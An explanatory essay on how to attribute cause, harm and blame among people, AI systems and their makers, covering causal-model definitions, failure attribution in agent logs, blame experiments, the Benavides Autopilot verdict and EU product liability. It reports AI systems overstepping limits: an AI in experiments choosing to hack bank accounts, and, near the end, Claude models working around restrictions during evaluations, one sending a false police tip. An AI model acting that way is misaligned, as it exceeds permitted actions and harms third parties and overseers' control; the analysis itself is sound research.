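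The definition then requires two main checks. First, some change to the other facts would have to make the loss depend on the suspected cause. Second, the loss must still happen if we keep that change, leave the suspected cause in place, and restore any of the events in between to what they really were.

| | Agent's command | Employee's script |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the other facts | Cancel the script | Cancel the agent's command |
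| Does the loss now depend on the suspected cause? | Yes | Yes |
| What really happened in between | The command removed the files | The script removed nothing |
| Is there still a loss with that restored? | Yes | No |
| Verdict | A cause | Not a cause |

The script fails the second check because it didn't actually delete anything. No other change to the facts would let it pass. In the clinic, both readers' misses pass the check, because each miss would have been decisive if the other reader had reported the growth.

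The verdict on the lost files depends on the model including the two intermediate events. A simpler model, in which the company loses the files if either the agent or the script acts, counts both as causes. Preemption is therefore a failure that records can resolve, and here a storage log with the time of each deletion is enough. Without one, nobody could tell this case from one in which both commands reached the files at the same moment.

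### A counterexample, and the hundred bystanders

Halpern also reports a case in which the definition gives the wrong answer. An assassin plans to poison a victim's coffee but decides against it at the last minute. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the coffee, and the victim drinks it and survives. By the two checks above, the antidote caused the survival, because survival would have depended on it if the assassin had used the poison. By the same reasoning, a company could credit its safety filter with protecting a user to whom the chatbot never gave dangerous advice.

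The coffee case has the same equations as a forest fire in which lightning and an arsonist's match were each enough to start the fire. The lightning and the match should both count as causes of the fire, so any definition that uses only the equations must give a wrong answer in one of the two cases.

Halpern's repair ranks situations by how normal they are. An analyst may test a suspected cause only by imagining situations at least as normal as what really happened. People don't normally poison coffee, so the analyst can't use an imagined poisoning to test the antidote, and the antidote no longer counts as a cause.

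The same ranking helps with omissions, for which the but-for test finds too many causes instead of too few. Suppose a software agent starts sending abusive messages to a company's customers one night, and 100 employees can press the button that stops it. The one on duty has fallen asleep. Any of the 100 could have stopped the messages by pressing the button, so all 100 failures to press it are but-for causes. In Halpern's version, a patient is assigned to one of 100 doctors, and none of them treats the patient. Doctors normally treat their own patients but not other doctors' patients, so only the assigned doctor's failure counts as a cause.

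A convention about duties, such as a staff rota, resolves the omission problem by identifying who was supposed to act. A fuller record of where everyone was that night would still show 100 people who could have acted. If the company never put anyone in charge of the button, no employee's failure stands out, and the omission that matters is the company's failure to assign someone.

Halpern acknowledges that this repair lets an analyst make almost any cause disappear by choosing a suitable ranking. Research on how people judge causes offers some guidance. People tend to treat an action as normal if it is common, morally right or in line with an agreed convention, but these standards can conflict. In the prescribing example, if most doctors sign the AI tool's suggestions without reading them, the lapse is normal in the sense of being common, even though it breaches professional duty.

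### Degrees of responsibility

Someone who accepts that both misses in the clinic were causes may still want to know how much each mattered. Chockler and Halpern define a cause's degree of responsibility as:

**Degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)**

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the harm depends on that cause alone. When the clinic needs two reports for a biopsy, each miss becomes decisive only if the other party reads correctly. That is one change, so *k* is 1 and each miss has a degree of ½. When one report is enough, each miss is already decisive, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of 1. The degrees need not add up to 1, so they are not shares.

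Their main example is an election, which translates easily to a panel of ten AI models and one doctor who decide by majority whether a scan is clear. The panel wrongly clears a scan with a tumour:

| Vote that the scan is clear | Doctor | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| 11–0, with models that can differ | 1/6 | 1/6 each |
| 6–5, with the doctor in the majority | 1 | 1 for each of the five that voted "clear" |
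| 11–0, with ten copies that always agree | 0 | 1 for the copies together |

In the first row, five other votes must change before any one vote is decisive. In the last row, the ten copies vote as a block. If the block had voted the other way, the doctor would have lost 10–1, so the doctor's vote could not have changed the outcome. The votes are the same in both rows, but the doctor's responsibility falls from 1/6 to 0 when we count the copies as one voter.

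In another of Wright's cases, one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and a second discharges 13, when 14 units are enough to cause injury. The second defendant's discharge is a cause if the first could have discharged any amount, such as 4 units, but not if the first could only discharge 15 units or none. Examining the equipment would show which is true, just as examining the software would show whether the ten copies could have disagreed.

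The formula has a weakness that more facts about a case would not fix. Suppose one voter controls 1,000 votes, which can be split between candidates, and another controls a single vote. If both back the winner, the voter with one vote still has a degree of responsibility of ½, because a single change, an even split of the 1,000, would make that vote decisive. Halpern suggests several alternatives. One is to give voters different weights. Another is to count the proportion of possible changes that would make the vote decisive. Only one of the 1,000 ways to change the large block would do so, so the small voter's degree would be 1/1,000. Halpern doesn't claim to know which version is best for legal use, and choosing one is a matter of convention.

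### No agreed alternative

So far the alternative has been fairly clear, such as the doctor seeing the tumour or the agent leaving the files alone. The alternative is less clear when someone asks whether an AI system as a whole caused a harm, because people may disagree about what would have taken its place. For crashes, researchers use reference drivers as the alternative. For a chatbot, it could be no AI, another AI, or the same AI behaving properly.

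Suppose that a man with chest pain describes his symptoms to a chatbot at midnight. It replies that he has probably strained a muscle and should see a doctor at eight if the pain continues. In fact he is having a heart attack. He sees a doctor at eight and survives with permanent damage to his heart. Suppose we also know what would have happened otherwise:

| What replaces the chatbot's reply | What the man does | Outcome | Effect of the actual reply |
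|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Waits until noon | He dies | It saved his life |
| A rival chatbot | Sees a doctor at eight, on the same advice | The same damage | None |
| The same chatbot, following its maker's safety rules | Calls an ambulance at once | Full recovery | It caused the damage |

Data can help fill in this table, since anyone can send the man's message to the rival chatbot, but they can't show which row to use. As with crashes, that choice needs a convention suited to the purpose. A regulator deciding whether to allow medical chatbots needs the first row, and a health service choosing between two products needs the second. A court deciding whether the reply was defective needs something like the third. But it should not let the maker alone decide what "properly" means, because a maker with lax rules would then never be at fault.

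Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a dispute over which comparison to use. A diagnostic system that is more accurate than human readers overall misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the system with a human reader, who would probably have caught the tumour. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes possible under that policy.

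Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, use the human-only baseline. They consider systems in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. They call an error "avoidable" if a human working alone would not have made it, and "inevitable" otherwise. They assign responsibility for avoidable errors to the AI and to whoever designed the rule for passing on cases, which follows naturally from the baseline.

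But they reach the same verdict on an inevitable error if the AI never passed the case to a human, even though asking one would have changed nothing. They reason that a responsible AI system should always consider whether human help could reduce the risk. That may be a sensible rule, but it judges conduct against a standard rather than by what would have happened otherwise.

### Two definitions of harm

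Researchers have also tried to include the baseline in the definition of harm. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares a person's outcome with the outcome that a default action would have produced. The harm is the amount by which the person is worse off, or zero if they are no worse off.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. With no treatment as the default, the results for 100 patients are:

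| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover | 80 | 80 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 10 |

The net gain is 30 lives either way, so an AI system that only maximised recoveries would rank the two treatments equally. Richens and colleagues argue that doctors prefer the first treatment because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it, and they propose giving harm extra weight in the system's objective. Calculating the harm requires a causal model of each treatment, because recovery rates alone only narrow it to a range, as with the bounds from group data.

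Beckers and colleagues define harm using a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level rather than a better one. They use a version of Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation, so an action can cause harm without passing the but-for test. The harm is "strict" if the alternative action would not have led to an even worse outcome.

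In one driving example, an automated car detects a stationary vehicle ahead. The car is designed to give its driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over, but it will hit the vehicle in eight. It steers into a safety fence, and Bob is injured, though less badly than he would have been in the collision. If the only other option was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob says that with a warning he could have steered round the vehicle. If he is right and a warning was possible, the car strictly harmed him. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which options to include in the model.

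The two groups criticise each other's definitions. Beckers and colleagues object that if harm is measured against a default action, anyone who performs the default does no harm. A doctor who follows clinical guidelines and gives a patient a drug that causes a rare, severe allergic reaction would have harmed nobody if the guideline treatment were the default. Richens and colleagues reply that harm is always relative to a comparison. Someone asking whether the drug hurt the patient should compare it with no treatment, and by that comparison it did.

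Richens and colleagues give their own counterexample, in which an officer decides not to try to rescue a drowning soldier. An enemy sniper then kills the soldier. If the officer had swum out, a second sniper would have shot the soldier instead. Richens and colleagues think it obvious that the officer's decision did no harm, because the soldier would have died anyway. The rival definition counts the decision as harmful, because it allows an analyst to hold fixed the fact that the second sniper never fired. They also point out that a related measure by Beckers and colleagues assigns some harm to Treatment 1, because some patients who die on it would have survived on Treatment 2.

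Preemption is harder for Richens and colleagues, who deal with it by letting the analyst count only some of the causal paths. In one of their examples, a thief steals $1 from a man just before a better thief would have taken $2. In the other, someone shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The same equations describe both cases, but most people would see harm in the theft and perhaps not in the shooting. Richens and colleagues therefore ignore the second thief and include the torturer. Beckers and colleagues object that without a principled way to choose the paths, the analyst has too much freedom to get the desired answer.

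This objection is fair, but the definition from Beckers and colleagues leaves the default level of wellbeing similarly open. For the man with chest pain, Richens and colleagues would need to know which reply is the default, and Beckers and colleagues would need to know whether he was entitled to expect a full recovery or only to do no worse than he would have done alone. Both groups regard this flexibility as a strength. The definitions make it easier to locate a disagreement, but resolving it requires a convention about what people are owed.

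### When exposure spreads and changes

Even with an agreed baseline, the comparison may be impossible to measure. Standard methods assume that one person's outcome doesn't depend on who else is exposed, and that the exposure is the same for everyone. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption. Parikh and colleagues argue that AI violates both parts.

The first violation is interference, in which one person's exposure affects another person. Suppose 5 per cent of pupils become depressed in schools where nobody uses a companion chatbot. In similar schools where half the pupils use one, the figure is 8 per cent for users and 7 per cent for non-users, perhaps because the users spend less time with their friends. A study comparing users with non-users within those schools would find a difference of only 1 percentage point, even though the chatbot's arrival added 3 points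 for users and 2 for non-users.

The right data can resolve this for groups. Researchers could randomly assign schools to have access or not, and vary the share of pupils with access between schools. Resolving it for one pupil is much harder, because a class of 20 has over a million possible combinations of users and non-users (2²⁰), and the pupil's outcome could differ in each.

The second violation is that a personalised model is a different treatment for each person. Researchers can still estimate the average effect of access to the product by adopting the convention that all access counts as the same exposure. With logs, they could also group users whose conversations were similar. But if one user's version of the chatbot was unique, no comparison group received it, and more data could not supply one.

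Users also adapt to the system. Suppose that doctors make errors in 4 per cent of cases with an AI tool and 8 per cent when it is out of order, so the tool seems to prevent half of their errors. But if similar doctors who never had the tool make errors in 5 per cent of cases, most of that difference arises because its users have lost practice. "Without the tool" can mean switching it off today or never having introduced it. Data from hospitals that never adopted the tool would help to estimate the error rate in the second case, but someone still has to decide which comparison matters.

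Parikh and colleagues' proposed study of chatbots and depression faces all of these difficulties. It would follow adolescents aged 13 to 17 with no previous diagnosis for 12 months, using self-reports and app logs. The researchers would have to separate the chatbot's effect from that of the activities it displaced, while the chatbot changed between measurements.

### Replaying the AI but not the human

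Engineers can rerun a chatbot much as they can rerun a software agent. Suppose they send the man's message about his chest pain to the original chatbot 100 times, and 70 replies advise him to wait until morning. Then they restore a safety instruction that the company had removed, and only 10 replies give that advice.

Because the output varies, the replay produces two rates instead of a single answer, and the bounds from group data apply. The probability that the missing instruction was a but-for cause of the bad reply is between 86 and 100 per cent. More runs would make the two rates more precise but would still leave a range. Engineers could get a definite answer by reusing the random numbers from the original run, if they had a record of them. But they would be assuming that the same numbers belong with the changed instruction, and that assumption is a convention they cannot verify by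 observation.

A replay cannot show how the man would have responded to different advice, because the log contains only his response to the advice he received. In a longer conversation, this problem begins as soon as one of the chatbot's replies changes, because the user's next message was an answer to the old reply. Engineers could have another AI model play the user, but they would then learn only how the simulated user behaves. Records of other patients can show how often people call an ambulance when a chatbot tells them to, but no evidence can show for certain what this man would have done.

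### Finding the decisive error in agent logs

When all the participants are AI agents, engineers can in principle replay all of them. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) notes that this takes a lot of computing. Many researchers therefore have a language model read the log of a failed task and identify the error that caused the failure.

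Their standard test is a benchmark called Who&When. Its target is the decisive error, the step whose correction would have rescued the task, together with the agent that took it. Several steps may qualify, and the benchmark's convention is to choose the earliest. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested recent models in October 2026. The shorter logs, which an algorithm generated, average 9 steps, and the longer, hand-crafted ones average 29:

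| Model | Right agent, shorter logs | Right step, shorter logs | Right agent, longer logs | Right step, longer logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |

The best score for finding the step was 52 per cent on shorter logs and 39 per cent on longer ones. Both are far better than guessing, but neither is good enough to decide who is liable for a failure. The scores on longer logs differ by multiples of 3.57 points, which implies a test set of only 28 logs, so the difference between 36 and 39 per cent is a single log.

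These scores come from asking the model directly, and other methods can do better. Liao and colleagues trace how errors spread through the log before choosing a step. They improved on the previous best results for finding the step by 4.40 percentage points on the shorter logs and 3.45 on the longer ones. Zheng and colleagues found that small models hold more information than their answers show. When they asked Qwen 7B about the shorter logs one step at a time, it identified the right step in 13 per cent of them. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity identified it in 48 per cent.

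A high score would still mean only that a method agrees with the experts who labelled the logs. Those experts judged which correction would have rescued the task, but they did not rerun it to check. Liao and colleagues' method also relies on a model to make this judgement. Engineers could check the labels by replaying tasks wherever they can restore the original conditions.

Researchers define the target error in different ways, and replays would not settle which one to look for. *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, a benchmark from April 2026, defines the failure step as the earliest point after which every possible continuation fails. *ASCon* (2026) allows several agents and steps to be at fault in the same log. *DCFA* (2026) reports that TRAIL, another benchmark, identifies every error in a log.

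Suppose an AI planner writes the wrong date for a trip at step 2. At step 6, an employee approves the plan without reading it, and at step 8, a booking agent buys a non-refundable ticket. Under the Who&When convention, the decisive error is the planner's mistake at step 2. Under the definition in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, failure becomes inevitable at step 8, so the blame falls on the booking agent, which only followed the plan. A list of all errors would include steps 2 and 6.

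Overdetermination is a problem here too. If the planner had also chosen the wrong city at step 3, correcting either mistake alone would not have fixed the trip, so no single step would meet the definition of a decisive error, even with perfect replays.

Choosing the earliest error is reasonable for engineers who want to know what to repair first. But as a way to divide responsibility between people and AI, it favors whoever acts last. The employee who approved the plan could have prevented the loss by reading it, but escapes blame because the planner's mistake came first. In the prescribing example, the same convention would attribute the harm to the AI tool and never to the doctor.

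## From cause to blame: dividing responsibility between people, AI systems and their makers

A rule that picks out the earliest error, or the last one, doesn't show whether anyone deserves blame for it. Blame also depends on what a party knew, what it could have foreseen and what it had a duty to do. Suppose that in the prescribing example a laboratory had mixed up two blood samples, so the kidney results looked normal when the doctor read them and signed. The signature would still be a but-for cause of the illness, though few people would blame the doctor.

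### Blame as expected responsibility

Chockler and Halpern turn part of this idea into a formula. They start from the degree of responsibility, which is 1 for a decisive cause and less when other things would have to change first. Someone about to act is often unsure which situation they are in, so the formula averages over the possibilities:

**Degree of blame = sum over all situations of (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)**

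The uncertainty may concern the facts, such as whether the patient has weak kidneys, or how the world works, such as what the drug does to weak kidneys. With invented probabilities, the doctor's position before signing might look like this:

| Situation | Degree of responsibility | Probability, kidney results unread | Probability, results read |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dose is safe | 0 | 97% | 4% |
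| The dose is dangerous and only this signature releases it | 1 | 2% | 64% |
| The dose is dangerous and a colleague's order also releases it | ½ | 1% | 32% |
| **Degree of blame** | | **0.025** | **0.80** |

The doctor's degree of blame is 0.025 based on their actual beliefs and 0.80 based on the beliefs of a doctor who had done the check. The formula doesn't determine which column to use, because that depends on the doctor's duties. Chockler and Halpern point out that different legal theories have used both, as well as the agent's beliefs after the harm. This third option usually increases the blame, because by then the agent has seen the outcome.

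The degree of blame also depends on how we describe the harm. Suppose the tool's maker expects one poisoning per 100,000 prescriptions, and doctors will write a million with the tool. The maker's degree of blame for poisoning one particular patient is 0.00001. For the outcome "the tool poisons at least one patient", it is above 0.999, because the maker could be almost certain that somebody would be hurt.

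### A formula for human-AI teams

Qi and colleagues apply a similar idea to an organisation that lets an AI system handle some decisions alone. Their 2024 framework compares this policy with an alternative, such as leaving every decision to people:

**Blameworthiness = discount × (chance of harm under the policy − chance of harm under the alternative), or 0 if that is negative**

The discount is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much money or effort the policy saves. If errors rise from 5 to 8 per cent and the savings justify a discount of 0.5, blameworthiness is 1.5 percentage points. The framework does not set the discount, so someone has to decide how much extra harm a given saving excuses.

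In their example, an AI model looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays and passes uncertain cases to a doctor. No real doctor took part, and a stronger AI model played that role. Compared with the stand-in doctor working alone, the team's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.896 to 0.831. Qi and colleagues treat the drop of 0.065 as the measure of blame for the policy, and then assign responsibility for each error:

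| Type of error | Errors | Responsible party |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor would have avoided it | 73 | The AI and the designer of the rule for passing on cases |
| The doctor would have made it too, but never saw the case | 83 | The AI and the designer |
| The doctor saw the case and made the error | 2 | The doctor |

Under the framework, the AI and the designer are responsible for 156 of the 158 errors, or 99 per cent. If they were judged only by what the doctor would have done, they would be responsible for 73, or 46 per cent. The difference comes from the framework's rule that an AI system should always consider asking for help. The framework also doesn't divide responsibility between the AI and the designer, as a hospital would need to do if it bought the tool from another company.

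The formula can hide individual harms, as a comparison of group rates can, because it assigns zero blameworthiness to any policy that prevents more errors than it introduces.

### How people assign blame

Jurors and the public assign blame without using formulas. In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, by Carro and Lagnado, 50 people read about a user who asked an AI to "generate money quickly". The AI decided by itself to hack bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' blame ratings averaged 78.4 for the AI and 45 for the user.

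Later experiments changed who chose what, and added other parties:

| Scenario | User's blame | AI's blame | Developer's blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack (repeat) | 50 | 74 | – |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | – |
| User orders the hacking | 87 | 47 | – |
| AI orders a human to hack | 87 | 57 | – |
| AI asks a human for money, human chooses to hack | 94 | 26 | – |
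| User orders the hacking, developer had ignored a warning from tests | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| AI chooses to hack, developer had skipped proper tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |

When one party chose the crime and the other had asked only for money, participants mostly blamed the one who chose it. When both parties knew about the crime, participants blamed the human more, regardless of which one gave the order. Giving the AI freedom to choose its goal as well as its means made almost no difference.

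Including a developer in the scenario lowered the user's blame from 50 to 36 but did not significantly change the AI's. The drop is odd because in that version the user had also gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised, against the developer's instructions. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user's actions were the same. The participants, all from Britain and the United States, judged only variations on one bank robbery, so the exact scores may not carry over to other harms.

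Awad, Levine and six co-authors (2020) seem to have found the opposite in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. They described cars with a main driver and a second driver who monitored the first. Either driver could be a person or a machine, and a pedestrian died in every case. When the second driver wrongly overrode a safe decision, participants put the blame on that driver, and it made no reliable difference whether the driver was human. When the main driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it, participants blamed the human more than the machine.

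In the first study, 786 participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine on blame and cause. In the fifth study, which used realistic newspaper articles and a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the gap was only 2.6 points. The human was rated higher in all five studies, but the size of the gap depends on who is asked and how.

The two sets of experiments conflict less than their headline results suggest. In the scenario that gave 78.4 against 45, only the AI had done something plainly wrong, as in the wrongful override. The case in which the user orders the hacking is closer to a crash with two mistakes, and the human gets more blame in both. A human in the car also has a duty to drive or monitor, which the user of a general assistant usually doesn't have.

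One result doesn't fit this explanation. The user who went shopping had failed to supervise the AI, much like an inattentive second driver, but participants rated the user's blame at 36 and the AI's at 68. They may have cared more that the AI chose to commit a crime than that the user failed to notice it, whereas a car that fails to detect a pedestrian has made no such choice.

### The nearest human

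Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human closest to an automated system tends to be blamed for its failures, even when that person has little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because Elish saw blame on the operator as protecting the technology and the company behind it.

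In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, whose job was to take over when necessary, had been looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 investigation found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had reduced the number of operators per car from two to one.

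Awad and Levine, writing before the operator's case was decided, note that a county prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal liability. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The only criminal punishment therefore fell on the nearest human, as Elish would predict.

The case supports Elish's view that blame can move away from a company, but it is a weak example of the other part of the claim, that someone takes the blame for events beyond their control. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. The operator therefore had a duty and a realistic chance to prevent the death. But people are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, and the NTSB criticised Uber for not guarding against this.

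### The responsibility gap

A driverless car has no operator to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can act in ways that neither their makers nor their users could predict or control. It would then be unfair to hold the makers or users responsible, and it makes little sense to hold the machine responsible, which leaves nobody responsible for the harm.

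One reply to Matthias is that a maker can be to blame for a harm without having foreseen that particular harm. The maker of the prescribing tool could predict that the tool would poison some patient, though not which one, and chose to release it anyway. This reply works for familiar kinds of harm but is less convincing for kinds that no careful developer would have thought to test for.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four responsibility gaps with artificial intelligence* (2021), distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and the active duty to prevent harm. Closing one may leave the others open. For instance, an insurer can compensate a victim without anyone explaining why the system failed.

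Carro and Lagnado argue that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because participants readily blamed developers. But willingness to blame someone doesn't show that the person deserves it. The philosopher John Danaher warned in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016) that people who want to punish somebody may settle on a scapegoat, and the high blame ratings for developers could reflect this.

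### Comparative fault and the Autopilot verdict

Courts have to decide who is responsible, because somebody has to bear the loss. Under comparative fault, a jury gives each party a percentage of the responsibility, and the court uses these percentages to decide who pays. *Benavides v. Tesla* was the first case in which a federal jury did this for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system.

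According to Insurance Journal (2026), George McGee was driving through Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. His Tesla crossed an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. According to The Express Tribune (2025), the jury put the victims' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $42.6 million. McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant, so the verdict did not require him to pay. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate.

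The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending after a round of briefs in July.

According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), the victims argued that the car should have had three extra features: limits on where Autopilot could be used, a camera to monitor the driver, and braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The Chamber, which supports Tesla, replies that McGee was overriding the system by pressing the accelerator, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It adds that braking for hazards outside the lane could make cars stop for imaginary threats and be hit from behind.

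These arguments mix cause with blame. The claim that blocking Autopilot on that road would have prevented the crash is a counterfactual about cause, and it holds only if McGee would then have watched the road. Blame depends partly on what other manufacturers offered in 2019, because that affects how much anyone could fairly expect of Tesla. It also depends on what Tesla knew. The victims' lawyer, quoted by DW, argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways but chose not to stop drivers from using it elsewhere.

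The same percentages can lead to very different payments, depending on the law and on who was hurt. For a loss of $129 million, a company with a 33 per cent share might owe:

| Who sues, and under what rule | Company pays |
|---|---|
| A bystander, where each party pays only its own share | $42.6 million |
| A bystander, where the victim can collect everything from one party | Up to $129 million |
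| The driver, where the driver's own share is deducted | $42.6 million |
| The driver, where anyone mostly at fault gets nothing | Nothing |

Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers, and that in most states a driver who was 67 per cent at fault would have collected nothing. In such a case, reducing the driver's share of the blame from 67 to 49 per cent could be worth tens of millions of dollars.

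The percentages also affect the argument over punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to the $200 million award partly because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That argument is weak by itself, since a party with the smaller share may still have acted recklessly. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, three states want the court to limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages if it doesn't overturn the verdict. Tesla's share of compensatory damages is $42.6 million, so the limit would be about $128 million. If the jury had put Tesla's share at 50 per cent, the limit would have been about $194 million.

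Awad and Levine expected juries to be lenient toward carmakers when the driver had also made a mistake. The 67 to 33 split of blame between driver and carmaker is consistent with that expectation, but the punitive damages are not.

### Lawsuits over chatbot-related deaths

Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two American teenagers, died by suicide in 2024 and 2025. Carro and Lagnado write that both had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot and had told it about suicidal thoughts. Setzer's family sued Character.AI, and Raine's sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

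In Setzer's case, a federal judge allowed product liability claims to go ahead in 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided how to divide the fault. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death. It argued in court that he had been having suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had told him more than 100 times to seek help.

A conversation with a chatbot may still be a cause of suicide in someone who was already at risk, but the earlier risk makes it harder to show what would have happened without the chatbot. American courts have also traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of legal causation, with exceptions for defendants who had a duty to prevent it, such as a hospital caring for the patient.

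In these cases, the chat log is unusually strong evidence of which warning signs were available to the company, because it records exactly what the user disclosed and how the system replied. Whether the company "knew" something that only its software had received is a question of duty, much like the case of the doctor and the unread kidney results. The log can't show what the user would have done after a different reply.

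### Proof under the new European rules

Victims often lose because the company holds the evidence they need to prove causation. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, is meant to correct this. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury.

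A claimant must still establish a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes that a defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

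In the prescribing example, the patient could ask for the tool's logs and test results. If these showed that the tool regularly ignored kidney function, the court could presume that the defect had caused an illness typical of an overdose. The patient would not need a study showing a doubled risk. Like the burden of proof, a presumption only determines who loses when nobody can find out the cause.

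Under the directive, the maker also cannot reduce what it owes the patient by pointing to the doctor's mistake. The maker pays in full and can then try to recover some of the money from the doctor or the hospital under national law. The patient's own fault can still reduce the payment.

### A developer, its evaluators and a model

The makers and users of an AI are harder to separate when one company builds, tests and uses it. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

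In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The model's action and its access to the live internet were both but-for causes of the false tip. Blame depends on what the people who set up the evaluation could have expected. Before the first such incident, they might have thought this kind of behaviour unlikely. After it, the same set-up would deserve more blame, provided that somebody had noticed the incident. The delay in detecting the incident can't have caused the tip, but it matters because it prolongs the period in which a developer can say that it didn't know.

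Dividing responsibility between the model and the evaluators would help engineers decide whether to retrain the model or restrict the evaluators. It would hardly matter to the police, because Anthropic is responsible for both. If an outside firm had run the evaluation, the two companies might have needed to work out what percentage of the responsibility each one bore.

### What a percentage of fault measures

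The 33 per cent assigned to Tesla in *Benavides* is a combined judgement of blame and cause. It can't be Tesla's share of the cause, because but-for causes don't have shares that add up to 100. The American Law Institute, a body of legal scholars and judges, told juries in its 2000 restatement of the law on apportionment to consider both the nature of each party's conduct, including its awareness of the risk, and the strength of the causal connection. There is no fixed rule for weighing one against the other.

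Such a judgement could still be a measurement of sorts if different juries reached similar figures, but the blame ratings suggest they might not. In the first bank-hacking experiment, the user's average blame rating was 45 with a standard deviation of 35, so individual answers were spread over most of the scale. If juries of twelve averaged independent ratings with that spread, two juries hearing the same case would differ by about 11 points on average. In *Benavides*, where each point was worth $1.29 million in compensation, that difference would be nearly $15 million. Real jurors hear far more evidence and discuss it, which might narrow or widen the gap.

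The division of blame also depends on which parties are included. Participants could rate every party in the hacking case as highly as they liked, and in one version the scores for the user, the AI and the developer added up to 187. A jury's figures, however, must total 100, so adding a party to the verdict form takes points away from the others even if their conduct was the same.

Percentages of fault are therefore more useful for deciding who pays than for describing what happened. A jury that assigns 67 per cent to the driver and 33 per cent to the other party has probably judged the driver's conduct to be worse, but the difference between 33 and 30 per cent may reflect only who sat on the jury.
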